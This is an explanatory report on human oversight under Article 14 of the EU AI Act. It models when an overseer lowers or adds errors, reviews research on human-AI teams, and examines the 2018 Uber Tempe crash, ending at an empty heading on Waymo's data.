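# Human oversight of high-risk AI under the EU AI Act: when human control helps and when it hurts

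## What the AI Act requires of human oversight

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places few or no duties on most ordinary software. Companies may sell and use "high-risk" systems in the EU only if the systems meet a list of requirements. One of these is human oversight under Article 14, which means that people must be able to watch a high-risk system while it runs and step in when something goes wrong.

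Few people object to human oversight in principle. A person can notice that a scan belongs to the wrong patient or that a vehicle is heading for a ditch. But oversight can also make things worse when a person overrules a machine that was right or reacts too late. The Act's wording determines how much room it leaves for such failures, and it requires rather less than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests.

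### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways, both set out on the European Commission's *Article 6* page. One is through product safety law. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, and if that product needs a conformity assessment by a third party (an outside check that it meets the legal requirements) before it is sold. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives robot-assisted surgery as an example.

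A system can also be high-risk because of how it is used. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Only specified uses within each area count, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and rating a person's credit.

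In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, with changes that matter most for products. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, software that serves only convenience, performance or non-safety quality control does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The regulation also removed machinery from the products to which Article 14 applies directly. Machinery makers will instead meet equivalent requirements under the EU's machinery law, which the Commission must extend in time for August 2028. Civil aviation is also handled separately, through aviation rules in which the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account. For products that remain directly under the Act, such as medical devices, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law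 already protects people equally well. In those cases it can limit the application of Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14. The oversight duties for a factory robot, a hospital scanner and a CV-sorting program may therefore end up in three different legal texts.

Providers may exempt an Annex III system from the high-risk class if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or only does preparatory work for an assessment. They may never exempt a system that profiles people. Providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies, but they must document their assessment and register the system.

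In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, the European Commission rejects the argument that a system is low-risk because it only advises the person who makes the final decision. Classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, and a human reviewer does not change that purpose. Human involvement can help to show that a task is preparatory or narrow, but a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by adding a human sign-off.

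In the draft's public benefits example, a tool that finds the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance for a caseworker may count as preparatory. A tool that recommends an outcome in the individual case does not, even though the caseworker still makes the final decision. Similarly, visa software that files scanned documents into fixed folders can qualify for the exemption, but software that labels them "useful" or "less useful" cannot. This seems right, because if a nominal reviewer were enough, nearly every system in Annex III could leave the high-risk class, including those whose reviewer approves outputs without reading them.

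### Who owes which duty

The Act divides most of the work between two parties. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system in a professional capacity. Suppose a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants, and a hospital buys it to hire nurses. The firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The Act describes the recruiter, who reads the ranking and can depart from it, as a natural person to whom the deployer has assigned human oversight. This report calls that person the *overseer*.

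Under Article 25, as the European Commission notes in the general part of its draft, a deployer can take on a provider's obligations by putting its own name on a high-risk system, modifying it substantially, or using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. A hospital that bought a general chatbot and used it to rank applicants would take on those obligations by the third route.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

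The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, and the Digital Omnibus left its wording alone.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that natural persons can effectively oversee them for as long as they are in use. "Natural persons" means human beings, as opposed to companies, so a second AI system watching the first would not meet the requirement by itself. The Act does not define "effectively", although much depends on how the word is interpreted.

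Under Article 14(2), human oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when people use the system as intended and when they misuse it in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. This applies "in particular" where such risks persist despite the other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity. The overseer is there largely to deal with what engineers call *residual risk*, the risk that remains after design and protective measures. Article 9 separately sets the order in which a provider must turn to design, protective measures and information for users.

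If the other measures work very well, little residual risk remains for the overseer to catch. An *independent safeguard* might also handle part of that risk. This is a protective measure that still works when the AI system and its overseer both fail, because it shares no critical parts with them. One example is a mechanical bumper that cuts a vehicle's power on contact. The legislators may not have intended it, but under paragraph 2 a provider with such safeguards can argue for lighter oversight. Paragraph 1 still requires some oversight, since it contains no exception.

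Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. The provider can use either or both of two types of measure. It can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a warning when an applicant's file differs greatly from the training data. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second recruiter read a sample of the rejected applications. The provider must work out both types before the system reaches the market. This is demanding because the provider must anticipate how people will work in the hospital's recruitment office without having seen it.

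Paragraph 4 is the longest and most concrete. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available;
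- (d) decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

*Automation bias* in point (b) is the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system reports, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. The provider only has to enable overseers to stay *aware* of this tendency. Whether awareness makes people rely less on the system is an empirical question, and a training slide about automation bias might satisfy the wording without changing anyone's behaviour.

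An *override* in point (d) is a human decision that replaces or cancels the system's output or action. Some overrides correct a mistake, but others are *wrong overrides*, which cancel a correct output. Point (d) covers both because it concerns the power to override, not how well people use it.

Point (e) presupposes a *safe state*, a condition in which the system can stay without causing harm. A CV-ranking program is easy to put in a safe state, because somebody can switch it off and read the applications themselves. A vehicle that has stopped clear of traffic is also in a safe state. An aircraft at cruising altitude has no comparable state, so its "stop button" has to hand control to someone who can keep flying.

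For remote biometric identification, paragraph 5 also requires at least two people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions.

The Act's recitals are introductory passages that explain the legislators' reasons and help courts interpret the articles, without creating duties of their own. *Recital 73* accompanies Article 14 and goes beyond it in two respects. First, oversight measures should guarantee, where appropriate, that the system has built-in operational constraints that it cannot override and that it responds to the human operator. Second, the recital calls for mechanisms that guide and inform overseers so that they can decide "if, when and how to intervene". An override power is of little use to overseers who cannot tell when to use it, and since much of their difficulty lies in that decision, it is odd that the articles contain so little about it.

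### What the deployer must add

Oversight tools need competent people to use them, so Article 26 puts separate duties on the deployer, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives in full. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's operation, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". If it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk of the kind the Act covers, it must stop using the system and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices such products. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, so that investigators can examine them later.

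Article 26 requires overseers to have authority, which is different from the ability to override a system's output described in Article 14(4)(d). A recruiter who has a working "reject this ranking" button but needs a manager's signature each time they press it has that ability but hardly any authority. Article 26 does not mention time or workload. Both can be read into "necessary support", but the article sets no limit on how many cases an overseer handles in an hour or how many machines one person watches. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures.

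Article 26 requires deployers to give oversight of high-risk systems to people with the "necessary" competence, but the Act sets no test for it, so deployers must work out what it means. The Digital Omnibus has softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy in Article 4, which originally required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level among their staff. Under the amended text from the European Parliament and Council, they must take measures to support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Article 26's stricter duty still applies, so a deployer cannot use the softer rule to excuse an untrained overseer.

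*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, describes teams that assume an organisational chart proves compliance with Article 26(2). This is a practitioner's impression, with no count of companies, but it is easy to believe because a chart can show that somebody holds the job without showing that the person understands the system or is allowed to contradict it.

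### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

People who work with automated systems usually describe oversight by the human's role. A person is *in the loop* if the system needs their approval for each output, like a bank employee who must confirm every loan decision the software proposes. A person is *on the loop* if the system acts without waiting for approval while they watch and can intervene, like the attendant beside a row of self-checkout tills. People are *out of the loop* if nobody is involved in routine operation, as with a spam filter that deletes messages before anyone sees them.

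Article 14 uses none of these phrases. It does not require a person to approve each output, apart from the special rule for biometric matches. Someone who monitors a system and can stop it appears to fit paragraph 4 quite well, so being on the loop should often be enough. A system with people wholly out of the loop is hard to reconcile with paragraph 1, which requires that people can oversee it while it is in use. Lawyers could argue either way about arrangements in between. For example, they could dispute whether an engineer who reads the logs each evening oversees a system "during the period in which" it is in use. The requirement of proportion in paragraph 3 might make that arrangement defensible for a slow, low-risk process, but it would be absurd for a moving vehicle.

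Article 14 also does not specify a reaction time. A provider can fit a stop button that an attentive person needs four seconds to reach, even if an accident can unfold in two. Paragraph 1 requires oversight to be "effective", which can sensibly be read to rule out oversight that always arrives too late, but an authority that wanted to enforce that reading would have to find a time limit elsewhere.

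The largest gap in Article 14 concerns the quality of oversight. The article sets no limit on the share of system errors an overseer may miss, or on wrong overrides. It also does not require anyone to compare the system's results with and without an overseer. A provider could therefore satisfy all five points of paragraph 4 without learning whether the overseer improves the results.

This vagueness is reasonably defensible, because the same few paragraphs have to cover exam scoring, robot-assisted surgery and the control of an electricity grid. A fixed reaction time would be meaningless for exams and possibly lethal in the grid, and a duty to approve every output would make some fast systems unusable. Rules that cover such a range have to be general, but they still need to be supplemented with specifics, most of which are not yet available.

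### When the duty begins, and what is missing

As of December 2026, no provider or deployer has to comply with Article 14. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I. The European Parliament and Council postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, because the technical standards and the appointment of national authorities were late.

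Older systems get more time. If a provider lawfully sold the first unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling more units without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. A ranking program from 2025 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but no such deadline applies to an old program in a private hospital.

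*Harmonised standards*, which are European standards written at the Commission's request, should supply much of the missing detail. Once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to conform with the legal requirements it covers, so in practice most engineers will read the standard instead of the Act. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, those bodies missed a first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The rest, including the one on human oversight, were still in development.

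Commission guidelines are the other possible source. The classification guidelines of May 2026, which include a passage on human involvement, are still a draft as far as the public record shows. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page calls them a draft and sets a 23 July 2026 deadline for public comments. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*, a compliance software company's blog article, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even then the guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Companies will probably follow them anyway, because the national authorities are likely to.

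Those guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk. The amended Act requires the European Commission to produce separate guidelines, on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, about what a company must do once its system is classified as high-risk. In its May draft, the Commission still referred to these as future work. The amended provision sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidance on combining the Act with product legislation, but no deadline for the guidelines that would cover Article 14.

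### Safeguard or source of error

The legislators treat the overseer as a safeguard against problems that the other requirements miss. The only human weakness they allow for is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 14 does not mention the opposite weakness, overruling a machine that was right. Yet there is evidence from several fields that overseers can add risk by cancelling correct outputs or by intervening late and badly. McClune (2026) criticises the conditions of the job in *AI's human in the loop means you*, saying that nobody has specified who the overseer is or how to do the work. McClune also recalls that several contractors whom OpenAI relied on to grade chatbot answers lost their jobs after using AI to do the grading. This anecdote comes from an opinion piece, and grading answers to train a model is a different task from supervising a system in use,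 but it does show human checkers using a machine to do their checking. Defenders of the Act can reply that a deployer who appoints untrained or powerless overseers is breaking Article 26, so the fault lies with the deployer and not the rule. That reply works for those overseers, but not where a well-trained person with full authority still does worse than the system would have done alone.

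## When an overseer lowers risk and when an overseer adds it

Even a well-trained overseer with full authority may not help on balance. The net effect depends on the system's error rate (e), the share of its errors that the overseer catches and corrects (d), and the share of its correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overrides (f).

### The break-even error rate

Take a system that gives one of two answers, such as "accept" or "reject", and assume for now that every mistake does the same harm. The overseer removes errors in a share e·d of all cases and creates new ones in a share (1 − e)·f. Oversight therefore lowers the number of errors only if

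e·d > (1 − e)·f, which is the same as e > f/(d + f).

Consider an overseer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 3% of correct outputs. That sounds like someone worth having. Their break-even point is 0.03/0.63, or about 4.8%, and 10,000 cases turn out as follows:

| System's error rate | Errors without the overseer | Errors the overseer misses | Wrong overrides | Errors with the overseer |
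|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 294 | 374 |
| 4.8% | 480 | 192 | 286 | 478 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 240 | 1,040 |

The same overseer nearly doubles the number of errors with the 2% system and nearly halves it with the 20% system. The 2% system produces 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, so an overseer who catches wrong outputs fairly well but overrules a small share of correct ones adds more errors than they remove.

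Real overseers can be worse than this one. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including errors that the researchers had planted. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If every disagreement had led to an override, the break-even point would have been 18.5%. But the experts often noticed a problem without changing their own rating, and errors that are noticed but not corrected don't count toward d.

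Review also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for when to review fields that software reads from financial documents. Review pays only if the chance of an error exceeds the error rate that remains after review plus the cost of review divided by the loss from an error. Suppose 2% of fields are still wrong after review, a review costs €1 and an error costs €50. Review then pays only for fields with more than a 4% chance of being wrong. If review is free and the remaining error rate includes the reviewer's own mistakes, this rule is the same as the break-even condition above.

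The rule applies to each field separately, so a deployer can send people only the doubtful cases. This raises e among the cases they review. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the model was wrong on 76 of the 122 test items it was unsure about, an error rate far above any plausible break-even point. But selecting cases well doesn't help much if reviewers then adopt the model's mistakes. People who saw the model's top two answers did significantly better only where the model was right (by 17.4 percentage points). Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could have been chance.

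### When some mistakes are worse than others

If an uncorrected error does r times as much harm as a wrong override, the condition becomes e > f/(r·d + f). With r = 10, the break-even point for the overseer in the table drops from 4.8% to 0.5%, so it makes sense to have them check the 2% system. If a wrong override is ten times as bad as an uncorrected error (r = 0.1), the break-even point rises to 33%, and they should leave even the 20% system alone.

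Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a comparison of this kind for failure detection. It uses the person's and the machine's rates of missed failures and false alarms, the losses from wrong decisions and the gains from right ones, and how often failures occur.

The harm from an override often depends on whether the overseer clears a flagged case or flags a cleared one. For example, a baggage scanner might handle 10,000 bags, 100 of which contain a weapon, and flag 95 of those along with 495 harmless bags. As before, the overseer corrects 60% of the scanner's errors and reverses 3% of its correct decisions. If they recheck the flagged bags, they clear 297 false alarms but let about three weapons through. If they recheck the cleared bags instead, they find three of the five missed weapons but flag another 282 harmless bags.

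If a missed weapon is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the overseer should recheck only the flagged bags. If it is a thousand times as bad, the overseer should recheck only the cleared bags and should not be allowed to cancel an alarm. These numbers are invented, but they show that a deployer may want an overseer to be able to override the system in one direction only. Article 14(4)(d) does not distinguish between directions, though the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" may leave room for such a limit.

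### When there is too little time

A time limit lowers d. If the overseer notices 60% of errors but can act in time on only a quarter of those, d falls to 15%. With f still at 3%, the break-even point rises from 4.8% to 16.7%.

Whether f stays the same depends on the system. A driver can brake needlessly at any moment, so having little time to react does not prevent wrong overrides. A payment system that completes each transfer within a second prevents both wrong and useful overrides. In that case d and f shrink together, the break-even point stays the same, and the overseer does less good and less harm.

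*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on operators in process plants and cockpits, concludes that if a failure unfolds within a few seconds and without warning, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. It adds that if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

### Noticing an error and deciding to act

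An overseer can miss errors because wrong outputs look much like right ones, or because the overseer wants a lot of evidence before objecting. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates these causes using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as spotting a blip on a noisy radar screen. Here the "signal" is an error in the system's output. The overseer's *sensitivity* is how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and their *response bias* is how readily they report an error given the same evidence.

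*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out the standard version, in which the evidence follows one bell curve when there is a signal and another when there is only noise. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The observer picks a threshold and responds whenever the evidence exceeds it.

An overseer with d = 60% and f = 3% has a sensitivity of about 2.1. With the same skill, they could raise their threshold until they wrongly overrode only 0.5% of correct outputs. They would then catch just 33% of errors, but errors with the 2% system would fall from 200 to 183, instead of rising to 374 as they do at the original threshold. If they lowered the threshold enough to catch 80% of errors, they would also override 10% of correct outputs and end up with about 1,020 errors.

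In theory, an overseer never has to make things worse, because they can always demand more evidence. In practice, they would need to know roughly how often the system errs and accept intervening in only about one case in 90. An auditor who only counted overrides would have trouble telling this overseer from one who had stopped paying attention.

Langer and colleagues extend the approach to unfair outputs. Somebody has to choose a standard of fairness first, because without one nobody can tell which outputs are errors.

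### Four conditions for effective oversight

Signal detection theory describes the judgement but not whether the overseer is in a position to act on it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- *Causal power*: they can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that doesn't work gives them none.
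- *Epistemic access*: they know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- *Self-control*: they can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander lacks this.
- *Fitting intentions*: they want to do the job properly. A racist who oversees university admissions and overrules high rankings for applicants of colour does not.

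Sterz and colleagues hold that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. It seems to follow that a deployer cannot fairly blame an overseer who did not meet one of them, such as a recruiter who was never told what the ranking program gets wrong.

The conditions are useful for diagnosing why d is low or f is high. For example, overseers who have to file a report after each override may let errors they have noticed pass. The conditions are less useful for predicting whether oversight will work, because epistemic access means "sufficient" knowledge, and the only sure way to find out whether an overseer's knowledge was sufficient is to look at the results. Sterz and colleagues say they left such terms vague on purpose, because different settings need different levels, and they do not try to settle how much effectiveness is enough.

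*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It also warns that oversight can introduce errors and biases. In the most demanding form of effective oversight it describes, the overseer corrects wrong outputs and relies on right ones well enough that person and system together outperform either alone.

### Why overseers catch fewer errors as systems improve

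The table above keeps d at 60% while the error rate changes. In reality d tends to fall as a system gets better.

One cause is that people are more likely to miss things that are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, and researchers have found the effect hard to reduce.

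Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse this as a change of threshold. If that is the whole explanation, f falls along with d, and the change may be sensible. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute it to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. In that case, deployers are paying for a safeguard that is absent whenever the overseer's mind wanders.

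A second reviewer may not fix this. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) combined the judgements of one, three, five and seven people who were labelling images. Using more judgements reduced errors in most conditions, but in one study, where only 10% of images were positive, it increased the share of positives that the group missed. If most people miss something, taking a majority vote usually won't correct the error.

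Checking also becomes less worthwhile for the person who does it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who weighs the time spent checking against the consequences of missed errors. The worker checks less as the system improves, until it is rational to stop altogether. Employers can try to pay workers to stay vigilant, but Bastani and Cachon (cited in *Flow-by-Flow*, 2026) show that the pay required rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

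Overseers who have to take control may also lack preparation and practice. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually run plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system can't do this, and has to act on very little information. Their skills have probably faded as well. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, but one who has only watched for months may overshoot and make it oscillate. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills.

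Later research supports much of this. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* summarises a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but left people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over after a failure. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Bainbridge advised that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most operator training, even if a company bought them to save on operators.

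There is less reason to expect f to fall by itself. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, a magazine article by researchers in the field, suggests that people want to contribute something, underestimate the system's accuracy, and trust human judgement more. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

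### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone but did worse than the better of the two working alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

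Results varied widely around the average. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI alone was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations. Tasks that required choosing between fixed options showed losses, while tasks that involved creating something showed a small gain that could have been chance.

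Two tasks from one study, run with the same set-up, show how much depends on the overseer. In both, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so their oversight made the results worse than the AI's own. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Because the AI's error rate was the same in both tasks, the difference must come from d and f. To reach 90%, the people identifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, which is plausible but remains a hypothesis.

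In October 2026 the same researchers published a second meta-analysis, limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It covered 1,955 results from 420 papers and found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results allow the second comparison. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is some evidence that the pattern is real.

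The newer analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. If this holds up, a deployer might get better results by giving the overseer a separate part of the work than by having them recheck everything. But the finding is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

The two analyses undermine the assumption that adding a person to a good system makes it safer by default, but neither proves that overseers usually do harm. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. That setup resembles an overseer in the loop, so the results apply less to one who watches a process and rarely steps in. Many of the experiments also used crowdworkers or students.

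### Measuring the three numbers

To know whether an overseer lowers or adds risk, a provider or deployer has to measure the overseer's effect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and experiments with real overseers, which need far more resources.

Showing that a system has a low error rate requires checking many outputs. In one of Lijo's examples, checking stops being worthwhile once the system errs in fewer than 0.85% of cases. Showing with 95% confidence that a system is that good requires auditing 352 outputs and finding no errors. Estimating d is harder still, because a system with a 2% error rate produces only 20 errors in 1,000 cases. Testers can plant extra errors, as *EduPanel* did, but this makes errors more common and so probably easier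 to catch than in real use. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a system's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it.

### Reasons the calculation leaves out

The break-even formula counts only harmful mistakes. The EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, also expects effective oversight to promote fairness and accountability. A rejected applicant may want someone to hear their side and answer for the decision, even if the number of errors stays the same. That is a good reason to have a person available, but that person need not review every output before it takes effect. A deployer could let an accurate system decide and have a person with real authority hear complaints.

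## Driverless cars and cars with a supervising driver

Several American cities now have three kinds of car on the same streets. In most cars, a person drives. In some, software steers and controls the speed while a person behind the wheel watches the road and takes over when necessary. In a few thousand robotaxis, nobody sits behind the wheel.

Engineers classify automated cars using a scale from SAE International, a standards organisation. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by US car insurers, summarises the levels. At Level 2, the driver must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. At Level 3, the car can drive without constant supervision in specified conditions, but someone must be in the driver's seat in case it signals that it needs help. At Level 4, the car needs no supervision in certain conditions, such as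 within a particular city.

A person supervising a Level 2 car is an overseer on the loop, and so is the safety driver in a car that a company is testing for driverless use.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. It could drive a set route by itself, but an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take control in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

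| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Approaches at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg, and classifies her first as a vehicle, later as an unknown object and a bicyclist | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Calculates that a collision is imminent, but does not brake hard | Still looking down |
| About 1 second | Continues towards Herzberg | Looks up at the road |
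| 0.02 seconds | Travels at 39 mph | Begins to steer left |

The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked away from the road for long periods throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Rough arithmetic supports this. The car was about 110 metres away when it first detected Herzberg. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard can stop from 45 mph in about 60 metres.

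At 1.2 seconds before impact, however, the car was only a little over 20 metres away, and no driver could have stopped it in time. Yet Uber's design relied on the operator at this point. If the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, it was designed not to use emergency braking just to reduce the force of the impact. Uber told the investigators that it had disabled emergency braking to avoid erratic behaviour. Needless hard braking is a real hazard, but Uber reduced it by leaving the most urgent cases to an operator who had very little time to act.

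The software also never correctly predicted Herzberg's path, and its design did not allow for jaywalking pedestrians, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. Uber's set-up switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. In the NTSB's view, this removed a layer of protection that Uber had not fully replaced.

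Uber had also weakened its human oversight. It used to put two operators in each test car but had removed the second. A camera filmed the remaining operator, but managers rarely checked the footage, which could have shown them that someone was using a phone. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, began to monitor attention in real time and made Volvo's safety systems available while its own system was driving.

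Supervision did sometimes work. Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. In one of them, a safety driver took control to avoid a head-on collision. Even with the same equipment, a supervisor can therefore help in one emergency and fail to respond in another.

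### Who took the blame

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The agency doesn't assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages.

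Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but a grand jury later indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this sort of outcome a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had limited control over the system's behaviour absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), using accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

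Tempe fits this description only in part. The operator had a working brake pedal and several seconds to use it, and she chose to stream a television show, so it would be strange to say that she bore no responsibility. But she had no say in whether the car could brake hard, whether Volvo's systems were on or whether a colleague sat beside her. The NTSB also called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If inattention is typical, an employer can predict it and has to plan for it.

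This matters for Article 14 because requiring an overseer also creates someone to blame. Before the Act became law, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine cited the Tempe crash to argue that the draft assumed designers had made effective oversight possible. It proposed that the conformity assessment include randomised trials testing whether people could oversee each high-risk system successfully, but legislators did not adopt the idea. The trials would have shifted some of the burden back to providers, who would have had to show that an ordinary person could do the job.

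### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Test operators are rare, but many ordinary drivers supervise a Level 2 system, which keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front. If a machine and an attentive person together were safer than a person alone, the owners of such cars should crash less.

In July 2024 the insurer-funded IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars. Neither found convincing evidence that it prevented crashes. IIHS concluded that partial automation was a convenience feature, unlike automatic emergency braking, which does prevent crashes. Automatic braking leaves the person driving and steps in only when a collision is close, whereas Level 2 automation relies on the person to supervise the system and step in when it fails.

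Crash and insurance records seldom show whether a driver had switched the system on, so a small benefit or harm on motorways could be hidden by the miles that people drove by hand. The studies also cover particular models, some now fairly old, and current systems are more capable. In its 2026 study of driverless cars, IIHS gives no crash rates for partial automation but warns that monotony reduces a supervising driver's attention and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

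### What Waymo's crash data show

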